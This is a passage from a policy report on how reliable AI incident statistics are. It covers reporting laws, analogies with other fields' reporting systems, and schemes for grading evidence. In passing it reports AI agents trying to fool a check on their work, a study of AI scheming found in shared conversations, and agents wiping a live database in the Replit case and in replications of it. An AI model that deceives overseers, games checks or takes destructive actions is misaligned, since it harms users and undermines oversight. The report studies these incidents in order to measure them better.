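| Harms per million uses | 10 | 4 | × 0.4 |
| Actual harms | 10,000 | 16,000 | × 1.6 |
| Share listed | 1% | 1.25% | × 1.25 |
| Entries | 100 | 200 | × 2 |

Someone deciding whether to use the product should look at the rate of harm, which fell from 10 to 4 per million uses. A health service that treats the victims has to prepare for 6,000 more of them. Neither the rate nor the increase in victims can be calculated from the number of entries.

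Something similar may have happened with chatbots and self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two entries on this for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of harmful conversations grew much less, from 2.4 million to 4 million. Conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm grew from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that were harmful fell from 60% to 33%.

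That fall depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own test results, which the researchers used to assume that bad responses became rarer from August 2025. Their model assigned a weight of only 59% to exposure rising while harm per conversation fell, 10% to both rising, and the rest to no clear classification.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out. If a database lists 1% of harms in each of two years and its entries double, then harms have doubled too. This holds only if the share listed stays constant, and there are several reasons to expect it to change.

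### Why the share listed changes

Public attention is the most obvious reason that counts can rise even when incidents don't. When AI is in the news, editors commission more stories about it and readers send more of them in. Databases can also feed this attention. Abraham and colleagues describe an example from 2026, when the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. Stories like that probably lead to more submissions about deepfakes, which would raise the next count.

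Attention can also fade as a type of incident becomes familiar. The first lawyer to cite an invented case made international news, but a similar incident now may not be reported even locally. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suspect that this fading attention now affects the AI Incident Database's count more than rising attention does. If they are right, the count understates how fast incidents are increasing.

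A company that hires more people to look for abuse will find more of it, even if the amount of harm hasn't changed. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's index of moderation actions and abuse reports grew 5.1-fold, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. Trout and colleagues point out that the index could have grown this much even if harm per message fell, because OpenAI may have become better at finding violations. The late disclosures by AI developers in 2026 had a similar effect on the public record, since some incidents that appeared in September had happened months earlier.

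Delays also move incidents from one year to another. *Whose Risks Count?* compares the date when a harm began with the date under which a database lists it, for incidents where both are known. The median gap was 117 days, and for a quarter of the incidents it was 485 days or more. A count for 2025 based on listing dates will therefore include many harms that began in 2024 or earlier. Counting by the date of the harm avoids this but undercounts the most recent months, because many incidents from those months have not yet been listed.

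### Attempts to correct the counts

Trout and colleagues tried to compare incidents with use. They combined database entries, lawsuits and abuse figures from OpenAI and Anthropic into one index, and user numbers, message numbers and spending into another. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. When they removed any single source, the fall was still at least 69%.

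This is fairly good evidence that recorded incidents are growing more slowly than use, but much weaker evidence that AI is getting safer. The same fall would appear if harm per use had stayed constant while the share of incidents recorded had dropped from, say, 10% to 2%. The researchers expect that share to be falling but do not estimate by how much. The index also combines harms that happened with harms that companies prevented, for example by banning accounts before they did any damage. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and would benefit if insurers thought those risks were manageable. However, the paper acknowledges these weaknesses and warns that the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

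Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for signs of scheming in more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X. Scheming is an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its users or developers do not share. They found 698 related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose 4.9-fold over that period. To try to correct for changes in attention, they compared this rise with the number of posts discussing scheming, which rose only 1.7-fold.

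If reports grew in step with discussion, attention would explain a 1.7-fold rise, leaving a further 2.9-fold rise unexplained, so publicity alone probably didn't produce the increase. But the comparison doesn't correct for use, and many more people may have been running AI agents in March than in October. The kind of people who post screenshots of misbehaving agents may also have changed. Some of the screenshots could be fake, although chatbot companies' links for sharing conversations are much harder to forge.

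California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, which gives a rare chance to compare a news-based count of incidents with a more complete one. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the official reports reached 22. The two counts were barely correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Allowing for reporting delays of up to six months raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could be due to chance.

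The comparison is a little unfair because the database also includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human driver in charge, and it was never meant to list minor collisions. Still, anyone who used its monthly count to judge whether collisions in California were rising or falling would have done little better than guessing.

The trend can also depend on whether incidents are counted per mile driven. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of self-driving incidents in the database was roughly flat, but the number per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues inferred that more driving, rather than more dangerous cars, explained the incidents. They may be right, but even if the rate had not changed, a decline that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

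Most AI systems have no measure of use comparable to miles driven. For deepfakes, the same researchers used the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a substitute, and corrected for attention with Google search data. The raw count of deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but the corrected series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high. However, a project's popularity among programmers is a weak measure of how many fakes people make with it, because one person with one program can produce thousands.

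Trends are hardest to establish for criminal misuse because nobody knows how many AI-assisted attacks criminals have tried. Failed attempts usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify the trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams and concluded that they could not. They did classify the trend in voice-cloning fraud, but only by dividing the harm by the number of people who could be targeted, rather than the number criminals had tried to deceive. That measure could show whether a person's risk of being defrauded had changed, but not whether the voice clones had become more convincing or criminals had made more calls.

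## Do legal duties to report make the record more reliable?

Until recently, the companies that held the best records of AI incidents could nearly always choose whether to disclose them. California, New York and the European Union have now passed laws that require some developers to report serious incidents to a government. These laws are too new to have produced a public record that anyone could check. The best evidence on whether they will help comes from older requirements to report data breaches, car crashes and faulty medical devices.

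### What the three laws require

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its model | Nearly the same | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
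| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Set by member states |
| What the public will see | Anonymised yearly summary, first due January 1, 2027 | Anonymised summary from January 2028 | No publication required |
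| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 in the original Act; later under a proposed delay |

In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. According to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't have to include logs, and the developer may correct it later but isn't required to.

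The penalty for failing to report is small for the companies it covers. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows fines only against "large" developers, which SB 53 defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is therefore less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under that section.

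New York's reporting deadline is harder to put off than California's. California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, and a company could argue that it hadn't discovered one because it was still investigating. New York's 72 hours can also begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

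Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers more ordinary harms. It applies to high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Indirect harm also counts, such as when a doctor acts on a system's faulty analysis. A wrongly refused loan could qualify if the refusal broke anti-discrimination law. A provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Such a link is close to what this report calls AI contribution, so providers' reports could supply evidence of it that news stories usually lack.

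The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. Two months later it proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so the change would in practice delay the reports too. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, again with no requirement to publish.

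### Which incidents would qualify?

Very few of the incidents in the public databases would trigger a report in California or New York. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped create a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Invented court citations, deepfake fraud and wrongly refused loans would not qualify. Even the October 2026 theft from Binance, which far exceeded the $1 billion threshold, would qualify only if a frontier model had evaded control or acted without meaningful human oversight.

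California said that the break-in at Hugging Face, an early test of SB 53, did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is unsurprising given the law's text, since nobody died or was injured. OpenAI's agents did try to fool a check on their work, but deceiving the developer counts only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside a test designed to elicit deception. The developer is the first to judge whether these conditions are met. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal, whose direct effects were minor, probably would not have qualified either.

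OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had already published an embarrassing incident, so it had little to lose from a rule that would make its competitors do the same. The request is still evidence that the threshold is too high to capture events that developers consider serious.

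A second gap is that SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models trained using fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations, however capable those models are.

Outsiders will learn little even about the incidents that qualify. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the yearly summary will contain only anonymised totals, omitting anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. If the first summary counts three incidents, a database editor won't be able to tell whether any of them is already listed. Researchers couldn't use the summary in a capture-recapture estimate either, because that requires matching individual events. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official page that tracks these summaries, shows none filed so far.

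Members of the public can also submit reports confidentially, through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But SB 53 requires Cal OES to review only the developers' reports, so it may ignore those from the public.

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy by having companies disclose what they know and the government check it. The report also concludes that California still has to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of its authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, so people with some stake in the law share that concern.

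### What data breach notices leave out

California's first law requiring companies to disclose data breaches took effect in 2003, and every US state now has one. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) collected notices from 14 state attorneys general and the federal health department. There were 8,019 filings about 4,080 breaches in 2025. Almost all come from the breached organisation or someone acting for it, so they confirm that the breach happened and are much stronger evidence than a claim on an extortion group's leak site.

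The details are much less complete. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse could obtain the letters sent to victims for 1,647 of the breaches. Only 17% of the letters named a specific attack method, such as phishing or ransomware, while 80% mentioned "suspicious activity". Only 111 used the word "ransomware", and many others probably described the same thing as "encryption" or "network disruption". Companies that avoid naming ransomware are unlikely to volunteer that an attacker used AI, even in the rare cases where they know.

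More than half of the filings came from agencies that publish only summary tables. Most of these filings came from Massachusetts, Texas, Indiana and Oregon, where the public can't see what companies told their customers. The cause was unknown for half of the year's breaches.

Notices also arrive late. Among 13,729 breaches from 2020 to 2025 with known dates, only about 10% led to a notice within 30 days, the limit that California has now adopted. The most common delay was 91 to 180 days. These figures overstate how many companies would break the new rule, because the delays are measured from the breach, while California's 30 days start when the company discovers it. At Conduent, which handles paperwork for companies and governments, intruders had access for 84 days before anyone noticed. But Conduent issued its notices between October and December 2025, at least eight months after the discovery,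 so most of the delay came after detection. Many ransomware victims take similarly long to disclose attacks.

California's old law required notice "without unreasonable delay", and the median company took 136 days to give it. A fixed limit should help, but 46% of the breaches reported in 2025 had no known date, so outsiders can't tell how long those notices took.

Official figures on scale can be badly wrong too. In December 2024 an intruder breached PowerSchool, whose software holds student records for thousands of school districts. The legal notices add up to fewer than 900,000 people, while press reports put the number at 62 million students and 9.5 million teachers. The official total is certainly too low, since most filings gave the number as unknown and PowerSchool did not file for districts that stored their own data. But the headline of the article that Privacy Rights Clearinghouse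 cites for the larger figure attributes it to the hacker, who was trying to extort money. After a year of mandatory notices, nobody outside the company could say which figure was closer.

Yearly totals depend heavily on how an analyst dates each breach. Notices filed in 2025 cover about 375 million people, but breaches first reported that year account for only 148 million. Most of the difference comes from the February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a payment processor that was still filing notices 20 months later. AI incident reports will have the same problem if developers amend them over months, as OpenAI did with its public account of the Hugging Face break-in.

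### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since June 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Its order covers vehicles that drive themselves and cars whose driver-assistance systems steer and brake under a person's supervision. NHTSA publishes the reports, so outsiders can examine them individually, which they will not be able to do with California's AI reports.

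NHTSA's first release of crash reports, in June 2022, was easy to misinterpret. It listed 392 crashes with driver-assistance systems over about ten months, and 273 of them (70%) involved Teslas. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and its cars transmit data after a crash. Some other manufacturers learned of a crash only if a customer complained, so they could have fewer crashes to report simply because they monitored their cars less. NHTSA warned against comparing companies for this reason, and because the reports do not include the miles each company's cars had driven.

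NHTSA also cautions that one crash can appear several times, since both the manufacturer and the operator may have to report it and each may file updates. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. A reader would most need these items to judge whether the automation contributed. Tesla had its crash descriptions withheld for years.

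In June 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. It also stopped requiring reports of property damage below $1,000 and of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was a towed car. Counts from before and after the change are therefore not comparable, and a fall in the second half of 2025 would be poor evidence that the cars had become safer.

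A company can also mislead the regulator in a report it files on time. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and it later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. A database editor who relied on the original filing would have missed the dragging. Still, the law made the omission punishable, and Cruise eventually had to correct the record. A company that leaves something out of a blog post faces no such penalty unless the omission breaks some other law.

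### Adverse event reports for medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, normally within 30 days of learning of them. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million such reports from late 2019 to the end of 2022. About 71% arrived on time and nearly 14% were late, and most of the late reports arrived more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event. The remaining 15% or so lacked a usable date. The study covered all devices, few of which contain AI, but manufacturers of AI devices report under the same rules.

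This record is much better than that of the breach notices, even allowing for the fact that the two reporting periods start at different points. Device makers probably do better because they have a fixed deadline, a single regulator and staff whose job is to file the reports. Frontier AI developers will also have a fixed deadline, but they will have so few qualifying incidents that none of them will get much practice at reporting.

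The FDA's public database has no field that identifies a device as using AI, so researchers have to match reports against a separate list of approved products. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) did this for about 950 devices in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* and concluded that the reporting system was not adequate for judging the devices' safety. The system's categories suit a cracked part or a dead battery better than a program that becomes less accurate when a hospital's patients differ from those in its training data. Doctors may never notice this loss of accuracy, and if they do, the reporting form gives them no obvious way to record it.

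Even a report about an AI device is weak evidence that the AI failed. In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell, Wang and colleagues read 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Most described problems with the data going into the device rather than errors by the algorithm.

### Seven design choices

Lawmakers made different choices when they designed the older schemes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reduces these choices to seven. The table lists the options for each, with SB 53 as an example.

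| Choice | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from failures; holding companies accountable | Some of both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies or others; a regulator or another body | Developers and the public, to an emergency agency |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and security |
| How far the risk developed | A hazard, a situation that exposes people to it, a near miss, or harm | Mainly harm |
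| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | Everyone, the recipient only, or nobody | The recipient and other authorities |
| What happens afterwards | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Possible sharing within government; an anonymised summary |

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Mandatory systems generally covered severe harm and sent reports to a regulator. Voluntary systems more often collected near misses, and worked best when the recipient had no power to punish. Few systems pursued both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages the frank accounts that learning requires. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may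 need several systems, each with one purpose.

Near misses matter because they far outnumber incidents that cause serious harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A rule like SB 53's would have left out almost everything that the hospital's staff reported.

Clear definitions in a reporting law matter as much as penalties. Some US states once exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. After states ended this practice, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a 2023 study by Kesari that Wei and Heim describe. The same study found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. These results suggest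 that duties to report change how companies behave, though a fall in complaints doesn't show that the reports were accurate.

Collecting reports from several kinds of people also helps. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had already filed. These additions are especially useful for reliability, because a controller's account can corroborate a pilot's. A developer's report under SB 53 will usually have no second account to check it against.

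Wei and Heim chose the nine industries for their well-developed reporting systems, so the sample is not a fair one. The comparison shows what such systems have in common, but not how many similar systems failed.

### Does the threat of a lawsuit make reports less honest?

McGregor argues that a frank account of a failure may end up with the other side's lawyers, and this applies to mandatory reports too. A company can comply with SB 53 by writing two cautious sentences. If it expects a lawsuit, it may also investigate less thoroughly so that it has less to disclose. Wei and Heim cite research finding that firms sometimes keep less documentation for this reason. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, but that doesn't by itself stop a plaintiff's lawyer from demanding the company's own copy.

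In a survey they also cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. That supports the argument, but the survey recorded only what physicians said they would do, which may differ from what they would actually do. In the Dutch ransomware survey, far more people said they would call the police than had done so after a real attack.

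The usual reply is to point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since the mid-1970s. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake can send an account to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details. They then remove names and other identifying details, and add many of the accounts to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it, with exceptions such as crimes and accidents. People have used the system to report hazards that no other source had revealed.

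But the confidentiality that makes a report more candid also makes it harder to check. NASA removes the names, so a reader can't ask the airline whether the event happened, and NASA does not verify most accounts. It warns users that the reports are subjective and can't show how common a problem is. By the grades this report uses, most entries are only claimed. They are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they are weak evidence that a particular event took place.

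This reporting model has also worked poorly outside aviation. US railways set up a similar scheme, again with NASA receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing to take part, because they compete fiercely, share little about their models, and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

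Removing a pilot's name hides one person among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an account detailed enough to be useful would often reveal which company wrote it. California's summary will have the same problem, which the office can avoid only by leaving out those details.

Aviation handles the liability problem another way, without removing names from its reports. After a serious accident, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates with access to the wreckage, the recorders and the company's staff. It publishes its findings but cannot fine anyone. US law bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages, although they can still use much of the underlying factual evidence. The airline therefore has less reason to obstruct the investigation, and the public gets an account checked by someone outside the company. SB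 53 requires California's office to review the reports that developers send, but not to investigate the incidents.

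## What evidence should an incident database require?

The new reporting laws will give the public little more than anonymised totals, so editors will still have to judge most AI incidents from incomplete evidence. Intelligence officers, drug safety reviewers and ransomware trackers have the same problem, and they deal with it by recording claims they can't yet prove and grading each one by how well supported it is. An AI incident database that did this could go on listing allegations quickly without presenting them as facts.

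### How other fields grade uncertain claims

NATO members use the Admiralty code, which gives each piece of intelligence a letter rating its source and a number rating its content. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) sets out the levels of both ratings.

| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
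| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but fits what else is known |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true: agrees with some of what is known |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful: possible, but nothing else is known |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Officers should choose the letter and the number independently. A habitual liar's report of a meeting would be rated E1 if three other people who saw the meeting confirmed it. An F means only that the source has no track record. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces guidance that such a source may still be trustworthy. A new extortion group would therefore start at F, not E, however suspicious it looked.

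In practice, officers struggle to make the two judgements separately. Icard cites a 1968 study of 695 ratings from US Army field exercises, in which 87% paired a letter with the matching number, such as A1 or C3. Three quarters of the ratings were B2, and officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations. Some matching is natural, because good sources are usually right. But readers learn very little from a code when most reports get the same grade, and AI incident editors could easily end up grading the same way.

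Drug safety reviewers use a scale from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC) to judge whether a drug caused a patient's illness. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) lists its six categories: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional and unassessable. The reviewer considers whether the illness began at a plausible time after the patient took the drug, whether a disease or another drug could explain it, and whether the patient improved after stopping. According to *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, "certain" also requires the problem to return when the patient takes the drug again, if such a test is necessary. "Conditional" is a temporary grade for a case that needs more data.

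*Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture*, a review of clinical trials, counted an adverse event only if the treatment was at least a "possible" cause, meaning that the timing fits but something else could also explain the illness. This low threshold makes sense when researchers are looking for danger signs, but it is too low to support a claim that the treatment harmed people. In many lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, the chatbot would probably also rate as a "possible" cause on the public evidence, since the conversations came before the death but an existing illness could also explain it.

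Detailed rules don't necessarily make reviewers more consistent. Mouton and colleagues gave four experienced reviewers 48 cases of suspected drug reactions. For each case, two reviewers used the WHO-UMC scale and two used a flowchart of fixed questions. The pairs using the scale agreed exactly on 34 cases, and the pairs using the flowchart on 22. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.61 with the scale and 0.27 with the flowchart. The reviewers complained that the flowchart steered them to "probable" when they thought the drug was definitely the cause. They all worked in one university department, so reviewers who don't work together might agree less.

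The scale of claimed, corroborated and confirmed is simpler because it depends on who supports a claim. In *What a leak-site post is and what its claims are actually worth*, Kjoelen describes how the security company Barracuda uses it for leak-site posts. Every post starts as "claimed", and an editor can look up whether anyone else has supported it, whereas "probably true" requires a judgement.

Kjoelen also advises readers to treat the total number of listings as an upper bound on activity. That is wrong for ransomware as a whole, because victims who pay quickly may never appear on a leak site, so the total can be far too low even if many listings are false. In the Dutch data, leak sites named 19 large organisations, while the police had files on 48 attacks.

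Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties in war, uses a similar ladder. It calls a case "confirmed" only if one of the warring parties accepts responsibility. A "fair" case has credible reports from at least two sources and likely military action nearby, and a "weak" case has a single source. Airwars also has a "contested" grade, which the leak-site ladder lacks, for cases in which sources disagree about who was responsible. AI databases need a similar grade, because two well-informed parties can give incompatible accounts of the same event.

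### What researchers have proposed for AI incidents

Raftari assigns the three evidence levels described earlier to individual claims rather than to whole incidents. The top level is primary documents, the middle is reputable journalism that attributes its claims, and the lowest is unverified material, including AI-generated answers. Unverified material can prompt a question but can't establish a fact. The rule is meant to prevent what Raftari calls source laundering, in which a publisher's name appears beside a paragraph and readers assume that the source supports every sentence.

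But the top level doesn't separate a company's account of its own conduct from a regulator's finding. *Attack Patterns in Cross-chain Bridges* (2026), a study of attacks on software that moves cryptocurrency between blockchains, separates them better. Its top level requires both an official report and an independent source. The second level requires at least two independent sources, and the third covers incidents with only the affected project's own report. The fourth covers incidents without an official explanation, for which the researchers relied on transaction records and outside reporting. More than 90% of the incidents reached the top two levels. The share would probably be lower for AI incidents, because anyone can inspect a public blockchain but only the developer can inspect an AI system's logs. The researchers also warn that the levels describe where evidence came from and don't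 strictly rank its accuracy.

The OECD's proposed standard form for reporting AI incidents, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), has 29 questions, narrowed from 88. The date of the event and the name of the AI system are optional. Seven questions are mandatory, including the submitter's relation to the incident, supporting material, and the AI system's link to what happened. The possible links include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, and human error. This is a good basis for separating AI involvement from AI contribution, but the form has no field for the strength of the evidence, so someone who guesses "direct cause" produces the same entry as someone who has read the logs.

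A simple label could partly fill that gap. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a classification scheme in the AI Incident Database that marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". It also discusses marking dates as known, estimated or unknown. But editors have not applied any of the database's classification schemes to all of its incidents.

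*The Agent Incident Registry* comes closest to a working system for grading evidence. Its maintainers merged 602 candidates into 487 records, each with a quotation from a source that establishes the event. They rated 457 records as high confidence and 30 as medium, a grade they allow when only a secondary report is available. They list another 52 leads without a retrievable source separately and exclude them from all statistics. They also record what the AI did separately from whether anyone was harmed.

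That separation let the maintainers calculate how much their doubts could change the results. In records where an agent acted, 33% involved real harm. The agent's role was debatable in 113 records across the registry, and the share could be from 27% to 42%, depending on how those cases are resolved. Most AI incident statistics don't include such a range. "High confidence" means only that a suitable source describes the event, not that the maintainers have investigated it.

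A single score is hard to interpret if it combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour. For their study of scheming, Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored posts out of nine and kept those with at least five. A post scoring five had to include a transcript or screenshot, but the evidence could be partial, the behaviour fairly minor or the credibility doubtful. A serious incident with doubtful evidence could therefore get the same score as a minor one with good evidence.

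### Checking the source and testing the cause

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, went further than the editorial audits described earlier. They compared 253 reported incidents involving AI agents with the most detailed source available for each, such as a company's own investigation or the victim's account. The original details matched the source in 168 cases, and 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Two cases conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. One of the two conflicting cases had a headline saying that an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

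30% of the incidents had a wrong detail, but fewer than 1% conflicted with the better source. This suggests that database editors should spend more time checking details than looking for invented incidents. The figures don't measure how many AI incidents are false, because Wang and colleagues counted a case as confirmed if it matched a victim's own account, which could itself be wrong, and AI agents did most of the checking.

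They also tested whether the reported causes were plausible. For 96 incidents, they built an offline copy of the situation and a matched control without the reported cause. In the Replit case, the agent did its development work on the same database that the live site used. Current models wiped the data in about half of the sessions with the shared database, and in none of the 15 sessions with a temporary one. Across all incidents, 89% of the 108 replications reproduced the reported harm.

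The method resembles stopping a drug and then giving it again, but nobody gets hurt. A successful replication is good evidence that the blamed feature can cause the harm, but it can't prove that the original event happened that way. It also doesn't measure AI contribution, because an AI agent does the work in both versions. Researchers would have to give the task to human programmers to find out whether a person would have made the same mistake.

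### Six rules suggested by the ransomware evidence

The ransomware research supports six rules for AI incident databases. Some already appear in proposals on AI incidents, and others are inferences from problems with extortion claims.

| Rule | What happened with ransomware | Origin of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grade each part of a claim separately | Groups that breached real victims made doubtful claims about how much they took | Published |
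| Record who benefits | A group can profit from claiming a theft that never happened | Partly published |
| Count independent origins, not articles | One intrusion at a supplier led to many separate entries | Partly published |
| Date each grade and recheck it | Many victims confirmed attacks months later | Mostly inference |
| Keep unconfirmed claims out of headline totals | One group's inventions could have created a false trend | Partly published |
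| Mark retracted entries instead of erasing them | Trackers removed an invented group after listing its victims | Inference |

Raftari and the registry's maintainers already grade or code separate parts of an incident. The OECD's form includes a question about who is submitting the report, which partly satisfies the second rule. But the submitter may be a neutral reader submitting an article based on a security company's press release. The database should record the interests of whoever first made the claim, in this case the security company.

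Counting origins matters because repetition can make people far too confident. In simulations with 16 reports, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) compared a method that treats every report as independent with one that tracks where each report came from. When all 16 reports had a single origin, the first method's stated range contained the true value 40% of the time, compared with 86% for the second. The gap closed as more reports became independent. An editor could write "one origin, 30 articles" beside a claim.

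When to recheck a grade depends on how long disclosure usually takes. The most common delay in US breach notices was 91 to 180 days, and some ransomware victims confirm an attack only years later. A first recheck after six months and a second after 18 would catch many late disclosures. If no new evidence has appeared by then, the claim should stay graded "claimed", because the lack of new evidence doesn't make it false.

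Database maintainers should specify which part of the claim their headline totals count. They could report, for example, 40 incidents in a month with corroborated AI involvement and another 90 in which only an interested party alleges AI involvement. The registry already excludes unsupported leads from its statistics, but a company's uncorroborated statement can still qualify as a source.

When a database deletes a false entry, copies elsewhere remain. MIT Sloan took down its ransomware paper, but news stories with the 80% figure stayed online. If the database posted a retraction notice at the entry's original address, anyone who followed an old link could see what had changed. Researchers could also calculate how often the database had been wrong, which they can't do if the mistakes disappear. The registry's permanent identifiers, which its maintainers never reuse, would make such notices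 easier to keep.

### The rules applied to three cases

The first case below is invented. A new extortion group, similar to 0APT, claims that its AI stole a million records from a manufacturer, and leaked server logs later show that no theft took place. The case's grades are those it would receive on the day of the claim. The other cases are the Binance theft and the 2023 court filing against Avianca.

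| Part of the claim | Invented extortion claim | Binance theft | Avianca filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happened | Claimed | Confirmed by Binance | Confirmed by the judge |
| It caused harm | Claimed | Confirmed: stolen funds | Confirmed: false precedents put before a court |
| AI involvement | Claimed | Confirmed by Binance: thieves hijacked its AI tool | Confirmed by the lawyers' admission |
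| AI contribution | Claimed | Disputed | Confirmed: ChatGPT wrote the invented decisions |
| Who did it | Claimed | Confirmed by the FBI, which blamed North Korea | Confirmed: two named lawyers |
| Scale | Claimed: a million records | At least corroborated: about $6.3 billion | Confirmed: at least six decisions |
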